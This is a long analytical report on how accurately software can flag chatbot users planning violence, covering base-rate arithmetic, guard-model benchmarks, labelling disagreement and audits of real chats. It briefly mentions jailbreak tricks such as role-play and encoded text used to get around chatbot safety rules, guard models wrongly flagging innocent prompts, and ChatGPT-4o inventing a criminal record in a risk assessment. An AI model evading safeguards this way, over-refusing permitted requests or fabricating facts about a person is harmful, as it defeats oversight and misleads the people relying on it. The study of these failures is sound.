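For half of its flags to be right before human review, the software could wrongly flag only one innocent user in about 1.1 million. Reviewers keep 80% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones. If half the cases need to be right only after review, the software could therefore wrongly flag 80 times as many innocent users, or about one in 14,000.

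Improving sensitivity barely raises precision. If the software caught all 1,000 planners at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would rise from 0.09% to 0.10%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would increase precision almost tenfold.

Such low rates are also hard to verify. If a system flags nobody in a test on n innocent users, we can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate no higher than one in 1.1 million would therefore take a test on about 3.3 million users with no false flags, and someone would have to establish that all of those users were innocent. The test should also use ordinary traffic, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends, because deliberately difficult innocent examples may make the system look worse than it is.

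### How rare attackers are

The figure of a billion users is realistic. On 3 December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item based on a Bloomberg report, reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

The estimate of 1,000 planners is much more of a guess, and homicide figures offer only a loose check on it. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide rate for 2024 at 5.1 victims per 100,000 people. At that rate, a billion people would suffer 51,000 homicides a year, or about 980 a week. That is close to 1,000, but the number of planners could be lower, because many killers don't plan anything and some have several victims. It could also be higher, because people who plan for months count in each of those weeks, and others plan attacks that they later abandon. The homicide rate also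 varies by region, from 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia to 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Mass shootings are far rarer. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 in the United States in 2025, each by a lone man. It includes only shootings in public or populated places where the attacker chose the victims and location at random or for their symbolic value, and it excludes gang violence. The FBI uses a different category, "active shooter" incidents. It counted 34 in 2025, according to *FBI Report* (2026), a summary by WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities. Nearly 68% of the 34 incidents involved planning and preparation. The five-year average was 43 incidents.

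The United States has about 340 million people, so 20 attackers a year is one for every 17 million people. At that rate, a billion people would include about 59 attackers a year. Replacing the example's 1,000 with 59, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, lowers the precision of the flags from 8% to 0.5% before review and from 88% to 30% after review.

A sensitivity of 90% is also optimistic, because the software can catch only people who reveal something to the chatbot. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026), in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, identified 370 mass public shootings in the United States between 1999 and 2024 and found warning behaviours or communications in 171 of them. Of the 175 perpetrators of those 171 shootings, 150 had communicated violent thoughts or plans to somebody beforehand. Such communication is therefore recorded for at most 150 of the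 370 shootings (about 40%), although evidence may be missing for the others. Of the 175 perpetrators, 69% did so in speech or text messages, 31% in general online posts and 17% in online messages to a particular person, with some using several channels.

Most of those attacks happened before ChatGPT existed, and some people may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. But if only half of all attackers wrote anything revealing, software that caught 90% of that half would have an overall sensitivity of 45%.

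### Signs of suicidal planning are much more common

The base rate is very different for suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over a million people a week (Dataconomy, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, 2025).

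Among a billion users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people, 1,500 times the number of attack planners in the example. Because of this difference, if two classifiers each had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 57% of flags for suicidal planning would be right, compared with 0.09% of flags for planned attacks.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because OpenAI's 0.15% counts people whose conversations contain certain signs, while the 1,000 are people who actually have a plan. A fairer comparison would use the share of users who write something threatening about another person. That share is surely much higher than one in a million, but OpenAI's post includes no estimate for violence against others.

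Even the 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI warns that, for conversations this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably, and that its system has to tolerate some false positives in order to detect a useful share of the real cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the reason. When a model does the counting, the share it reports is:

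measured share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose the true share was 0.10%, and a detector caught every case but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. The estimate would be about 0.15%, one and a half times the true share.

If the true share of users planning attacks were one in a million and the false-positive rate f were 0.1%, the measured share would be about 1,000 times too high. A researcher who knew both error rates exactly could correct for this, using p = (measured share − f) / (s − f). But if the estimate of f was off by even a thousandth of its value, the error would be as large as the true share. A company therefore can't learn how many of its users are planning attacks just by counting its flags.

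### Checks that share mistakes

People often misjudge the same conversations that software does. The table's figures, however, are based on human review removing 99% of false flags, whatever was flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* found that when its language model wrongly labelled something as a violation, experts usually judged it borderline and only rarely harmless.

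Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 innocent users in the bottom row of the table wrote fiction or used an idiom, and reviewers cleared all but nine of them. The other 1,000 wrote furious, believable threats with no plan to carry them out, and reviewers cleared only half. After review, 509 innocent people would still be flagged instead of 100, and precision would be 59% instead of 88%.

The same problem affects any cascade of checks on the same text. Multiplying the checks' error rates gives the correct combined rate only if the later check is as accurate on the cases the earlier one got wrong as it is on others. To measure how well its reviewers clear false alarms, a company has to test them on conversations the software flagged, because ordinary conversations would be far too easy.

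### Counting messages, chats or people

A false-positive rate means little unless we know what it is a share of, because a share of users and a share of messages can differ widely for the same traffic. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did, a sevenfold difference.

The difference can be even larger for false alarms. At five billion exchanges a day, the estimate used earlier for the cost of scanning, a billion users would average 35 exchanges each a week. If the software wrongly flags 0.001% of exchanges, it produces 350,000 false flags a week. If each flag fell on a different person, about 0.035% of users would be wrongly flagged. The example had 10,000 false flags because it applied the 0.001% rate to users instead of exchanges. With 350,000, precision before review would be about 0.3% instead of 8%.

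Errors also accumulate over time. If a system wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users each week, and the mistakes fall on people at random, the share flagged at least once in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^52 ≈ 5.1%

That is about 51 million people out of a billion. Real mistakes probably aren't random, though. The software may wrongly flag a crime novelist every week and most users never, so fewer people would be affected, but the novelist would accumulate many flags. A reviewer who looks for patterns over time might mistake these repeated errors for a sign of danger.

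Repeated scanning also gives the system more chances to find a real planner. In the 63 cases where Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi could determine how long a perpetrator had spent on research and planning, the average was about ten months. Software with a 10% chance of catching each planner in a given week would catch 98.5% of them within 40 weeks, if the weekly chances were independent. That assumption fails for someone who never discusses the plan with the chatbot.

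### Threats, plans and attacks

A scanner meant to find people who are planning violence, or who will commit it, faces a lower base rate than one meant to find threatening text. It also has a higher false-positive rate, because flagging someone who wrote an empty threat now counts as a false alarm.

This limits what better software can do. Suppose a model recognises threatening text perfectly, and 100,000 of the billion users write a convincing threat in a given week without having a plan. The model flags all of them, so its false-positive rate for planners is 0.01%, and fewer than one in 100 of its flags identifies a planner. To reduce these false alarms, the company would need information that separates planners from the rest, either from their other conversations, such as questions about a building's entrances, or from outside the chats.

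### The argument that mass screening must fail

Critics of government surveillance have long used this arithmetic to argue that searching everyone's data for terrorists could never work. In a well-known version, *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), the security expert Bruce Schneier imagined a system that sifts a trillion events a year, such as emails, phone calls and purchases, for ten terrorist plots. The system misses only one plot in 1,000 and raises a false alarm for 1% of innocent events. It would produce about 27 million false alarms a day, or a billion for every real plot. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million would still leave about 2,750 a day.

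Readers fairly objected in the comments that he was counting events when the police are looking for people. A 1% false-alarm rate applied to 300 million people instead of a trillion events would produce three million false alarms, or 300,000 per plot. That is thousands of times fewer, but the police still couldn't investigate three million people to find ten plots.

Schneier argues that data mining works well against credit card fraud but not against terrorism, and rarity is only one of his reasons. Thieves used about 1% of American cards fraudulently each year, many of them bought similar things, and a bank could check a false alarm with a phone call. Terrorist plots are rare, have no reliable profile, and are expensive to investigate.

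*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) estimates in an appendix the results of screening employees when at most one in 1,000 is a major security risk. Even under optimistic assumptions, the polygraph would flag at least hundreds of innocent people for each spy or terrorist it caught, and the test couldn't tell them apart. In 2008 the council called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", according to The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report* (2008).

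### The reply that a flag is a reason to look again

Defenders of screening answer that nobody has to treat a flag as proof. One of Schneier's commenters compared the approach to medical screening, in which doctors give many people a test that misses few cases, then give those who test positive a more precise one. Another described data mining as "a first cut", with people doing the analysis afterwards. OpenAI's human review follows the same logic.

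The reply is strongest against the idea that a system is useless unless most of its flags are right. Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (July 2006) discusses Floyd Rudmin's calculation about American surveillance of phone calls and emails. In the calculation's most favourable case, reproduced in *What is the probability that people are terrorists*, the system finds 90% of terrorists and wrongly identifies 3,000 innocent people. A person it identifies has a 23% chance of being a terrorist. Rudmin considered this worse than flipping a coin, and the system therefore useless.

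The system should be compared with picking people at random, not with tossing a coin. Rudmin's figures imply about 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, or one in 300,000. The system would narrow those 300 million people to a list of 3,900, including 900 terrorists, and investigators would find that list very useful. The main weakness of Rudmin's favourable case is that its false-positive rate of one in 100,000 may be unattainable.

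How high precision needs to be depends on what happens next. If acting on a correct flag brings a benefit B and acting on a wrong one does harm C, acting is worthwhile on average when:

precision > C / (B + C)

If the benefit is 100 times the harm, a precision of 1% is enough to justify acting. The estimate of the benefit, B, has to allow for the chance that the action achieves nothing, because the person would never have attacked or because the police visit doesn't stop them. The benefit and the harm are hard to compare, and the harm falls on innocent users who have no say in the decision. But the formula shows why a company might reasonably let software end a worrying conversation at a precision too low to justify calling the police.

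How well the second look works depends largely on what new information it adds. In the example, reviewers are 80 times as likely to keep a real case as a false one, so keeping a case multiplies the odds that it is real by 80. They might be that accurate when the software has flagged one sentence and the rest of the chat shows that it is from a novel. If they only reread the words the software flagged, they will probably do much worse. A bank checking a card purchase has an easier task because it can call the cardholder, who knows whether the purchase was genuine and, unlike someone planning an attack, usually has no reason to lie.

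Police can investigate further than the company, for example by checking weapon purchases or earlier complaints about the same person. These checks might strengthen a weak suspicion or rule it out without a visit to the person's home. But they help only if the company sends police a manageable number of cases. With the 0.1% false-positive rate in the example, police would receive 10,720 cases in a week, 10,000 of them involving innocent people, and Schneier's objection would apply in full. With a rate of 0.001%, they would receive 820, most of them involving real planners, and the reply to him would be right.

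Investigators can also find the same people in other ways, such as through reports from worried relatives. Schneier wanted investigators to start with a suspicion and direct the computers, instead of using computers to pick suspects. A relative's report provides that suspicion, and the base rate among reported people is presumably far higher than among all users. If one reported person in 100 had a plan, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce flags that were correct about 90% of the time, compared with 0.09% when the same software scans everyone.

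## Tests on labelled examples

The calculations so far assumed error rates, such as a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Researchers measure actual error rates by running a system on texts that people have labelled as threatening or harmless and counting how often its output differs from the labels.

Many of these tests report F1, a single score that combines precision and sensitivity:

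F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if sensitivity and precision are both high. A system with a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 17%, like the one in the first table of this report, has an F1 of about 28%. F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision does, so the same system can have a high F1 on a test in which half the texts are threats and a low one on a test in which few are.

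### Word counts and language models on the same threats

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, come close to directly comparing keyword filters with language models. They collected 915 threatening texts, 606 from a hate-speech dataset and 309 from a corpus of threatening English, and mixed them with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 harmless ones. They used 90% of each mixture for training and the rest for testing.

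One of their methods, TF-IDF, reduces each text to its word counts, gives rarer words more weight and ignores word order. Like a keyword filter, this method relies only on individual words, but a conventional classifier learns from examples which words tend to occur in threats. The researchers compared it with several other methods, including two language models: BERT, which is older and fairly small, and Llama-2, which has 7 billion parameters and which they trained further on the same examples.

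The table shows results for one of the two mixtures with 10,000 harmless texts. The counts follow from the accuracy and F-scores in the paper. For the BERT row, the researchers repeated the threats during training until there were as many threats as harmless texts.

| Method | Threats caught, of 95 | Harmless texts flagged, of 997 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 19 (20%) | 5 (0.5%) | 79% |
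| BERT | 67 (71%) | 109 (10.9%) | 38% |
| Llama-2 | 82 (86%) | 6 (0.6%) | 93% |

The word-count method rarely flagged harmless text, but it missed four out of five threats. Its accuracy was 92.6%, barely above the 91.3% that a program would get by never flagging anything. Llama-2 caught more than four times as many threats with only one more false alarm.

Each method chose the label to which it assigned the higher probability, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, so the table compares the methods at only one setting. The results also depend on the choice of harmless texts. When these came from a different dataset, the word-count method caught 44 of the 95 threats, with eight false alarms, but it may partly have learned differences in vocabulary between the two sources.

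The test also left out the texts most likely to cause false alarms, which are hateful texts that aren't threats. The hate-speech dataset contains more than 21,000 of these, such as insults and dehumanising remarks, but all the harmless texts in this mixture came from the "not hate" part. Llama-2 may therefore have learned to tell hateful text from other text, and the test can't show whether it would flag a furious insult as a threat.

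In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler word-count classifier on posts from Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and an incel forum. It labelled 73.6% of posts correctly when half of them were violent. When the researchers trained it on YouTube comments instead, it labelled 68% of the same posts correctly. The classifiers often missed euphemisms, coded language and historical allusions, such as a mention of guillotines in a post about politicians.

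### From Korean message boards to guard models

After a stabbing near Sillim Station in Seoul in July 2023, people in South Korea posted hundreds of messages threatening murder. Kwon and Kim (2024), in *Efficacy of Utilizing Large Language Models to Detect Public Threat Posted Online*, tested whether language models could pick out such posts without special training. They gathered 500 harmless post titles from the Korean forum DC Inside and 20 threatening titles from elsewhere. In each trial, a model labelled 40 harmless titles and ten threats, one at a time, as "threat" or "safe".

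GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 caught every threat, and wrongly flagged 2.1% and 3.5% of the harmless titles respectively. The paper's discussion gives GPT-4's accuracy on threats as 96.5%, but that figure matches PaLM 2's score on harmless titles. GPT-3.5 caught 99.2% of the threats but wrongly flagged 18.5% of the harmless titles. Kwon and Kim count GPT-3.5 as a success because their statistical test found no significant difference between its results and a perfect score, but a test that passes a model with so many false alarms isn't demanding enough.

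The threats were also unusually easy to recognise. One title describes a plan to kill 100 people at Gangnam Station at seven that evening. Nine of the ten examples printed in the paper mention killing, stabbing or a bomb, so a short word list would probably have caught them too. The trials reused the same 20 threats, so a model that misses about one threat in seven could still have achieved a perfect score.

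Researchers have since run much larger tests, many of them on guard models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. One part of the test uses 1,400 messages to a chatbot, with 300 harmless messages and 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, including physical harm. Across all 11 kinds, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of the harmful messages and none of the harmless ones when "controversial" messages were counted as harmful. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, flagged 93.5% of the harmful messages and 0.3% of the harmless ones.

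Because the test included only 300 harmless messages, Qwen3Guard's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, by the 3/n rule from the previous section. Waibl and colleagues also deliberately excluded borderline messages. The result shows that the best systems can separate clearly harmful messages from clearly harmless ones, but it gives little evidence of how they handle a dark joke or an ambiguous outburst.

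Scores for violence alone can be even higher. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces Arbiter, a guard model that considers a safe and an unsafe interpretation before it decides. Arbiter's F1 for violence and physical harm was 98.7% on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts that people might send to a chatbot. But such collections consist largely of requests, such as requests for help hurting someone. A high score on these collections doesn't guarantee that a model will catch a threat that requests nothing, such as "he'll be dead by Friday".

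### Innocent text that sounds dangerous

XSTest, a widely used test of false alarms, contains 250 innocent prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones. An innocent prompt might ask how to kill a computer process. Arbiter wrongly flagged 12 of the innocent prompts (4.8%) and missed six harmful ones. The faster model from Islam and colleagues, which reasons without writing out its steps, wrongly flagged ten (4.0%) and missed nine. Differences of two or three prompts are too small to show which model is better. Meta's Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only about eight innocent prompts but missed 40 harmful ones.

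*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard wrongly flagged 22 of 1,000 safe prompts designed to provoke false alarms (2.2%), compared with 11 of 805 ordinary ones (1.4%).

A false-positive rate of 4% on alarming text applies only to innocent users who write something alarming, so the share of all innocent users flagged would be smaller. Suppose that one innocent user in 100 writes something that sounds dangerous in a given week, and that the scanner flags 4% of those users and no other innocent users. It would wrongly flag 0.04% of innocent users, or about 400,000 people out of a billion. To make this calculation properly, a company would have to know how often its own users write such things.

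Unusual formatting can cause far more false alarms than alarming words. Waibl and colleagues took harmless requests and wrapped them in the tricks people use to get around a chatbot's safety rules, such as role-play scenarios and encoded text. Half of the detectors built to catch these tricks wrongly flagged more than 50% of the harmless requests. The median general-purpose language model flagged 14%. The researchers suggest that many specialised classifiers react to the surface features of an attack. A scanner for violent threats could make the same mistake and flag somebody who writes long, violent role-play for fun.

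Newer general-purpose models did better on these disguised requests, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4%, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and the two caught nearly the same share of attacks. The newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms in five of the six pairs the researchers compared, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks.

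### When people disagree about the right answer

Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a small guard model, reports that a notable share of the model's false positives came from questionable labels. Some prompts labelled "safe" contained questions about lethal methods or discussion of covertly poisoning someone, and the developers considered it reasonable to flag them. Developers have an interest in blaming the labels, but other research confirms that labels for violent text are unreliable.

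Chen and colleagues had three trained people read each of 30,000 posts and decide whether it was violent under a detailed definition. "I am going to kill you" counted even if the writer lived on another continent. A news report of a murder didn't count, and neither did a call for the United States to invade Canada, since an ordinary user can't order an invasion. The researchers treated the majority decision on each post as the correct answer, which gave them 243 violent posts.

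The readers disagreed about 676 posts, nearly three times the number labelled violent. In at least 433 of those, only one of the three readers saw violence. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to disagree about implied threats, satire, and sentences such as "If X happens, then people should Y". A classifier that agreed perfectly with any one of the readers would have seemed to make many mistakes.

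Labels also depend on the policy used to assign them. Arbiter, trained on WildGuardMix, wrongly flagged 6% of the safe prompts in that collection but 38% of the safe prompts in another, Aegis 2.0. A version trained on Aegis 2.0 wrongly flagged 13% of Aegis 2.0's safe prompts, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two collections count as unsafe.

Qwen3Guard's scores also depend on whether text it labels "controversial" counts as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter model an F1 of 91.4% on one test with the strict setting and 76.0% with the loose one, but 68.8% and 81.3% on another. The report's average of 90.0% over seven English tests uses whichever setting did better on each test. With either setting used throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a competing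 model, PolyGuard. The lower average is the fairer guide for a company scanning real chats, because it has to pick a setting without knowing the right answers.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), of the technology company Cisco, tried to reduce disagreement by writing better rules in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They replaced each category's one-paragraph definition with a long document they call a constitution. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. It has separate labels for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and for harmful content. The study covers harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, so its numbers don't carry over directly to violent threats.

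Berlin and Swanda measured the effect of definitions alone by having one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 test conversations under several published and in-house definitions. For hate speech, any two sets of labels, including a set by human annotators, differed on at most 2% of conversations. For non-violent crime, they differed on between 20.9% and 58.7%, because short definitions don't specify which crimes count.

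Different models then applied the same definition to real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 24 of every 1,000 conversations when they used the short definition of harassment, and in one of every 1,000 when they used the long document.

A disagreement rate of 24 in 1,000 can ruin a measurement of something rare. Suppose that ten conversations in 1,000 contain a threat under both of two reasonable definitions, and another 24 only under the broader one. A classifier that applied the broader definition perfectly would flag 34 conversations, but its precision would be 29% when measured against the narrower definition. Even a disagreement rate of one in 1,000 is high when the people being sought are closer to one in a million.

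Human annotators applied the long documents less consistently than language models did. Three annotators with the full document gave differing labels to 301 in 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime, compared with 84 for three language models. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38. The human annotators sometimes flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, although the rules excluded them. OpenAI relies on trained reviewers to correct its software, and this result suggests that longer rules alone won't make reviewers consistent.

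Small models had trouble too. In 93% of the cases where GPT-5.4 Nano, a very cheap model, disagreed with Opus under the long documents, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not. Nano reacted to harmful keywords and overlooked the exceptions, for example by treating fictional characters as real targets. The estimate that scanning every ChatGPT message would cost about $210 million a year is based on the cheapest model available, so a company might have to pay more for a model that follows the rules. However, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which OpenAI trained to apply written policies, came close to the largest models on most measures.

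Agreement between models is also limited evidence, because two models can agree on a label that most people would reject or that rests on a bad rule. The largest models still had 191 disagreements when given the long documents, and most of those that Berlin and Swanda checked were ambiguous cases. The models often cited different rules from the same document, and a person could settle the matter only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which is often the whole difficulty in judging a possible threat.

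### Comparing models with threat assessors

Some researchers have gone beyond labelling text and asked language models how serious a threat is. In *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, Riedman summarises his doctoral dissertation on the subject. He created the K-12 School Shooting Database, which records shootings at American schools. In an earlier study, 245 law-enforcement officers had rated the severity of six invented threats based on 1,000 real ones. Riedman gave the same threats to six language models.

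The models' average ratings were within one point of the officers', with no statistically significant differences, and the models' ratings varied less. The models' explanations focused on specific features of the threat, while the officers' explanations also reflected their experience, formal procedures and personal assumptions. Riedman concludes that a model could help human assessors, or even work alone at schools without trained experts.

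The lower spread could be valuable. If the same threat leads to an arrest in one town and a call to the parents in another, at least one response is probably wrong, and a more consistent assessor would reduce such differences. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

The evidence for accuracy is weaker. With only six threats, the study could easily miss a real difference between models and officers. More importantly, Riedman measures accuracy by closeness to the officers' average. If officers tend to overrate detailed threats and underrate vague ones, a model that does the same will look accurate. The six threats were also invented, so the study can't show how well the officers or the models predict violence.

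Threats that people actually made are also hard to label. *An Exploration of K–12 School Shooting Threats in the United States*, which Riedman co-wrote with Peterson, Densley and others, examined 1,000 threats made over four years. In 40% of cases it was unclear whether the threat was real or a joke. The people who made the threats were usually arrested and charged with a felony. After an arrest, as after the police visit described earlier, we can't tell what the person would otherwise have done.

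In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o and two trained assessors the file of one real person, disguised to protect his identity. All three applied TRAP-18, a checklist for assessing people who might commit lone-actor terrorism. Eight of its items are warning behaviours close to an attack, such as telling others about a plan, and the other ten concern a person's background. One of the researchers owns the checklist and earns money from it.

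ChatGPT and the two human assessors gave the same answers on the eight warning behaviours, finding a fixation, a direct threat and communication of intent to others. ChatGPT took less than two minutes, while each human took two and a half to three hours. On the background items, the humans agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.58). ChatGPT's kappa was 0.62 with one of them and 0.23 with the other.

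The researchers then reworded one background item that had confused ChatGPT and ran the assessment again. ChatGPT corrected its answer on that item but changed its answers on two others whose wording had not changed. It now reported a history of criminal violence, which it had previously marked as absent and neither human had found. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent. But an invented criminal record would be a serious error in a report to the police, and a high overall agreement score could easily hide it.

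As in Riedman's study, agreement here means that a model assesses a file much as a trained person does. That would be useful for sorting flagged conversations, since OpenAI's staff rate cases against structured criteria. But a study of one person can't show whether people who score high on those criteria go on to attack anyone.

### From test sets to real users

Many tests contain a far higher proportion of threats than real traffic does, often for good reason. Of the 30,000 posts that Chen and colleagues collected, only 0.81% were violent, even though two of the three sources have little moderation. On Reddit, which bans violent content, the share was 0.12%. A test set with such low shares would need an enormous number of posts to include enough violent ones, so the researchers tested their classifier on equal numbers of violent and non-violent posts.

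About 74% of its flags were correct in that test. If its error rates on violent and non-violent posts stayed the same across all 30,000, it would correctly flag about 179 violent posts and wrongly flag about 7,900 others, so its precision would fall to about 2%. A balanced test can still show which of two classifiers is better. Readers can also convert its results to any base rate if the researchers publish the sensitivity and false-positive rate separately, but they can't do this from an accuracy figure or an F1 score alone.

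Invented examples cause a different problem, which is that a classifier may score higher on text written by a related model. A model from the French company Mistral wrote 380 of the 1,100 harmful messages in *BELLS-O*. In the first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful messages and beat all the other systems by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues suspected that it was recognising the related model's style, so they had another model paraphrase the 380 messages. The small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Only about a third of the messages had been paraphrased, so its advantage on those must have been roughly nine percentage points.

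Tests on threats written by people can also give misleading results. Someone who announces a stabbing on a public forum presumably wants people to read about it, and names the place and time. A person confiding in a chatbot has no audience to frighten and may never state the threat in a single sentence. A system could therefore have high sensitivity on forum posts but do worse on private chats.

Most of the tests above also use single messages or short texts. A benchmark under development by the non-profit Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, will use longer conversations. Windeler and Rice describe it in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* An AI model will play a user who is vulnerable to radicalisation and might praise a terrorist attack or justify violence over a political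 grievance. Experts, including people who help extremists leave their movements, check that the scenarios are realistic. When the two organisations announced the project, they were still annotating conversations and planned to publish results later in 2026.

The benchmark will score the chatbot's replies, not a scanner's flags. Its conversations might still be useful for testing scanners if experts also labelled the user's messages.

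None of these tests records what the writers did afterwards. To measure how well a scanner predicts attacks, researchers would need private chats from people who later attacked someone and from the much larger number who wrote similar things and harmed nobody. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides some of this data. It analyses the private logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, and journalists had confirmed the events described by some of them. One user came to believe they had to kill OpenAI employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. But the logs came from volunteers, families and a support group, and the researchers selected them for signs of delusion, so they can't show how many people with similar violent thoughts go on to hurt others.

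A chatbot company has its users' conversations but usually doesn't learn what those users did later. Even when the police know who carried out an attack, they may never see that person's chats. Neither the company nor the police have much reason to follow up on people who wrote something alarming and then did nothing.

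## Audits of real conversations

Researchers audit a detector by running it over a large collection of real chats, rather than test messages, and checking samples of the results.

### A word list and a moderation model on the same messages

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for abuse aimed at chatbots, such as insults, threats and attempts to pressure a model into breaking its rules. They used a public collection of 777,453 English conversations, with about 1.5 million user messages to 25 models. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 on websites where people try out and compare chatbots.

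The researchers compared two detectors. One was their own word list, with 7 to 16 patterns in each of eight categories. One threat pattern matches "I will" or "I'm going to", then a verb such as "hurt" or "unplug", then "you" within the next 40 characters. In messages longer than 800 characters, matches in the middle don't count for most categories, because people tend to paste other text there. This rule removed about a quarter of the threat flags.

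The other detector was OpenAI's moderation model, whose labels came with the collection. For the main comparison, the researchers used its four categories for harassment and hate.

The list flagged 2.12% of user messages and the moderation model flagged 1.10%. They agreed on 97.2% of messages, but mainly because both left nearly everything alone. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used in the previous section, corrects for this:

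kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the two detectors would agree if each flagged its usual share of messages at random. Here it is 96.8%, so kappa is only 0.12, where 0 means no better than chance. Both detectors flagged 3,240 of the same messages, compared with about 350 expected by chance, but these were only a tenth of the messages the list flagged.

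A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged samples of the flagged messages. The last column of the table is the number of flags multiplied by the precision.

| Flagged by | User messages | Precision | Estimated correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Moderation model only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |

The list's flags were correct far more often than those that only the moderation model raised. (The 39.5% comes from samples of all the list's flags, but the list alone raised nine-tenths of those.) Requiring both detectors to agree would have kept only about 8% of the correct flags, and most of the flags it kept would still have been wrong.

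### Why the word list did better

This result shows that a trained model doesn't always beat a list of words, but the moderation model was built for a different task. It labels text as hateful or harassing no matter who the target is. In most of the messages that only this model flagged, the user asked the chatbot to produce something toxic, such as a racist story. Those labels may have been correct by the model's own definitions, but they counted as errors here because the user wasn't attacking the chatbot.

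The researchers also used different rules to check the two detectors. They counted a flag from the list as correct if the user had done what the category describes, such as pressing the chatbot for sexual material. They counted a flag from the moderation model as correct if the content was aimed at the chatbot. The same pushy request for an explicit story could therefore count as a correct flag for the list and a false alarm for the model.

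The list's precision also varied widely by category. It was 82% for jailbreaks (attempts to override a chatbot's rules) and 73% for sexual coercion, but 49% for threats, 30% for insults and 12% for profanity. In the category for hatred of particular groups, only one of 76 sampled flags was correct. Jailbreaks and sexual coercion accounted for roughly three-quarters of the list's correct flags. Without those two categories, its precision would have been about 15%.

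Jailbreaks are easy for a word list to catch because people copy them from one another. The list's 6,403 jailbreak flags contained only 2,199 different texts. Threats to attack a colleague are harder to catch because people don't copy them from a popular template.

The moderation model was also old. Its labels date from 2023, and OpenAI released a newer version in September 2024. It scored each message without the rest of the conversation. A current language model instructed to find abuse of chatbots would probably do much better. The researchers used such a model to decide which of the list's flags were right. One of them relabelled 107 items without seeing that model's answers and agreed with it on between 83% and 100%, depending on the task. Profanity was the only list category in that check, so no person verified the 49% for threats.

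That 49% is very weak evidence about planned violence, because a typical threat in the study was a user telling the chatbot to shut up or be deleted. "I'm going to kill my manager" doesn't match the pattern described above because it doesn't contain "you". If another pattern had matched it, the judge would have labeled it a false alarm because the target wasn't the chatbot.

The lesson that carries over is that a detector can perform badly because it uses the wrong definition. For example, a detector for "violence" in general would perform badly in a search for planned attacks. A keyword filter might even beat such a detector on a narrow task with fixed wording, such as finding a phrase from a known attacker's manifesto.

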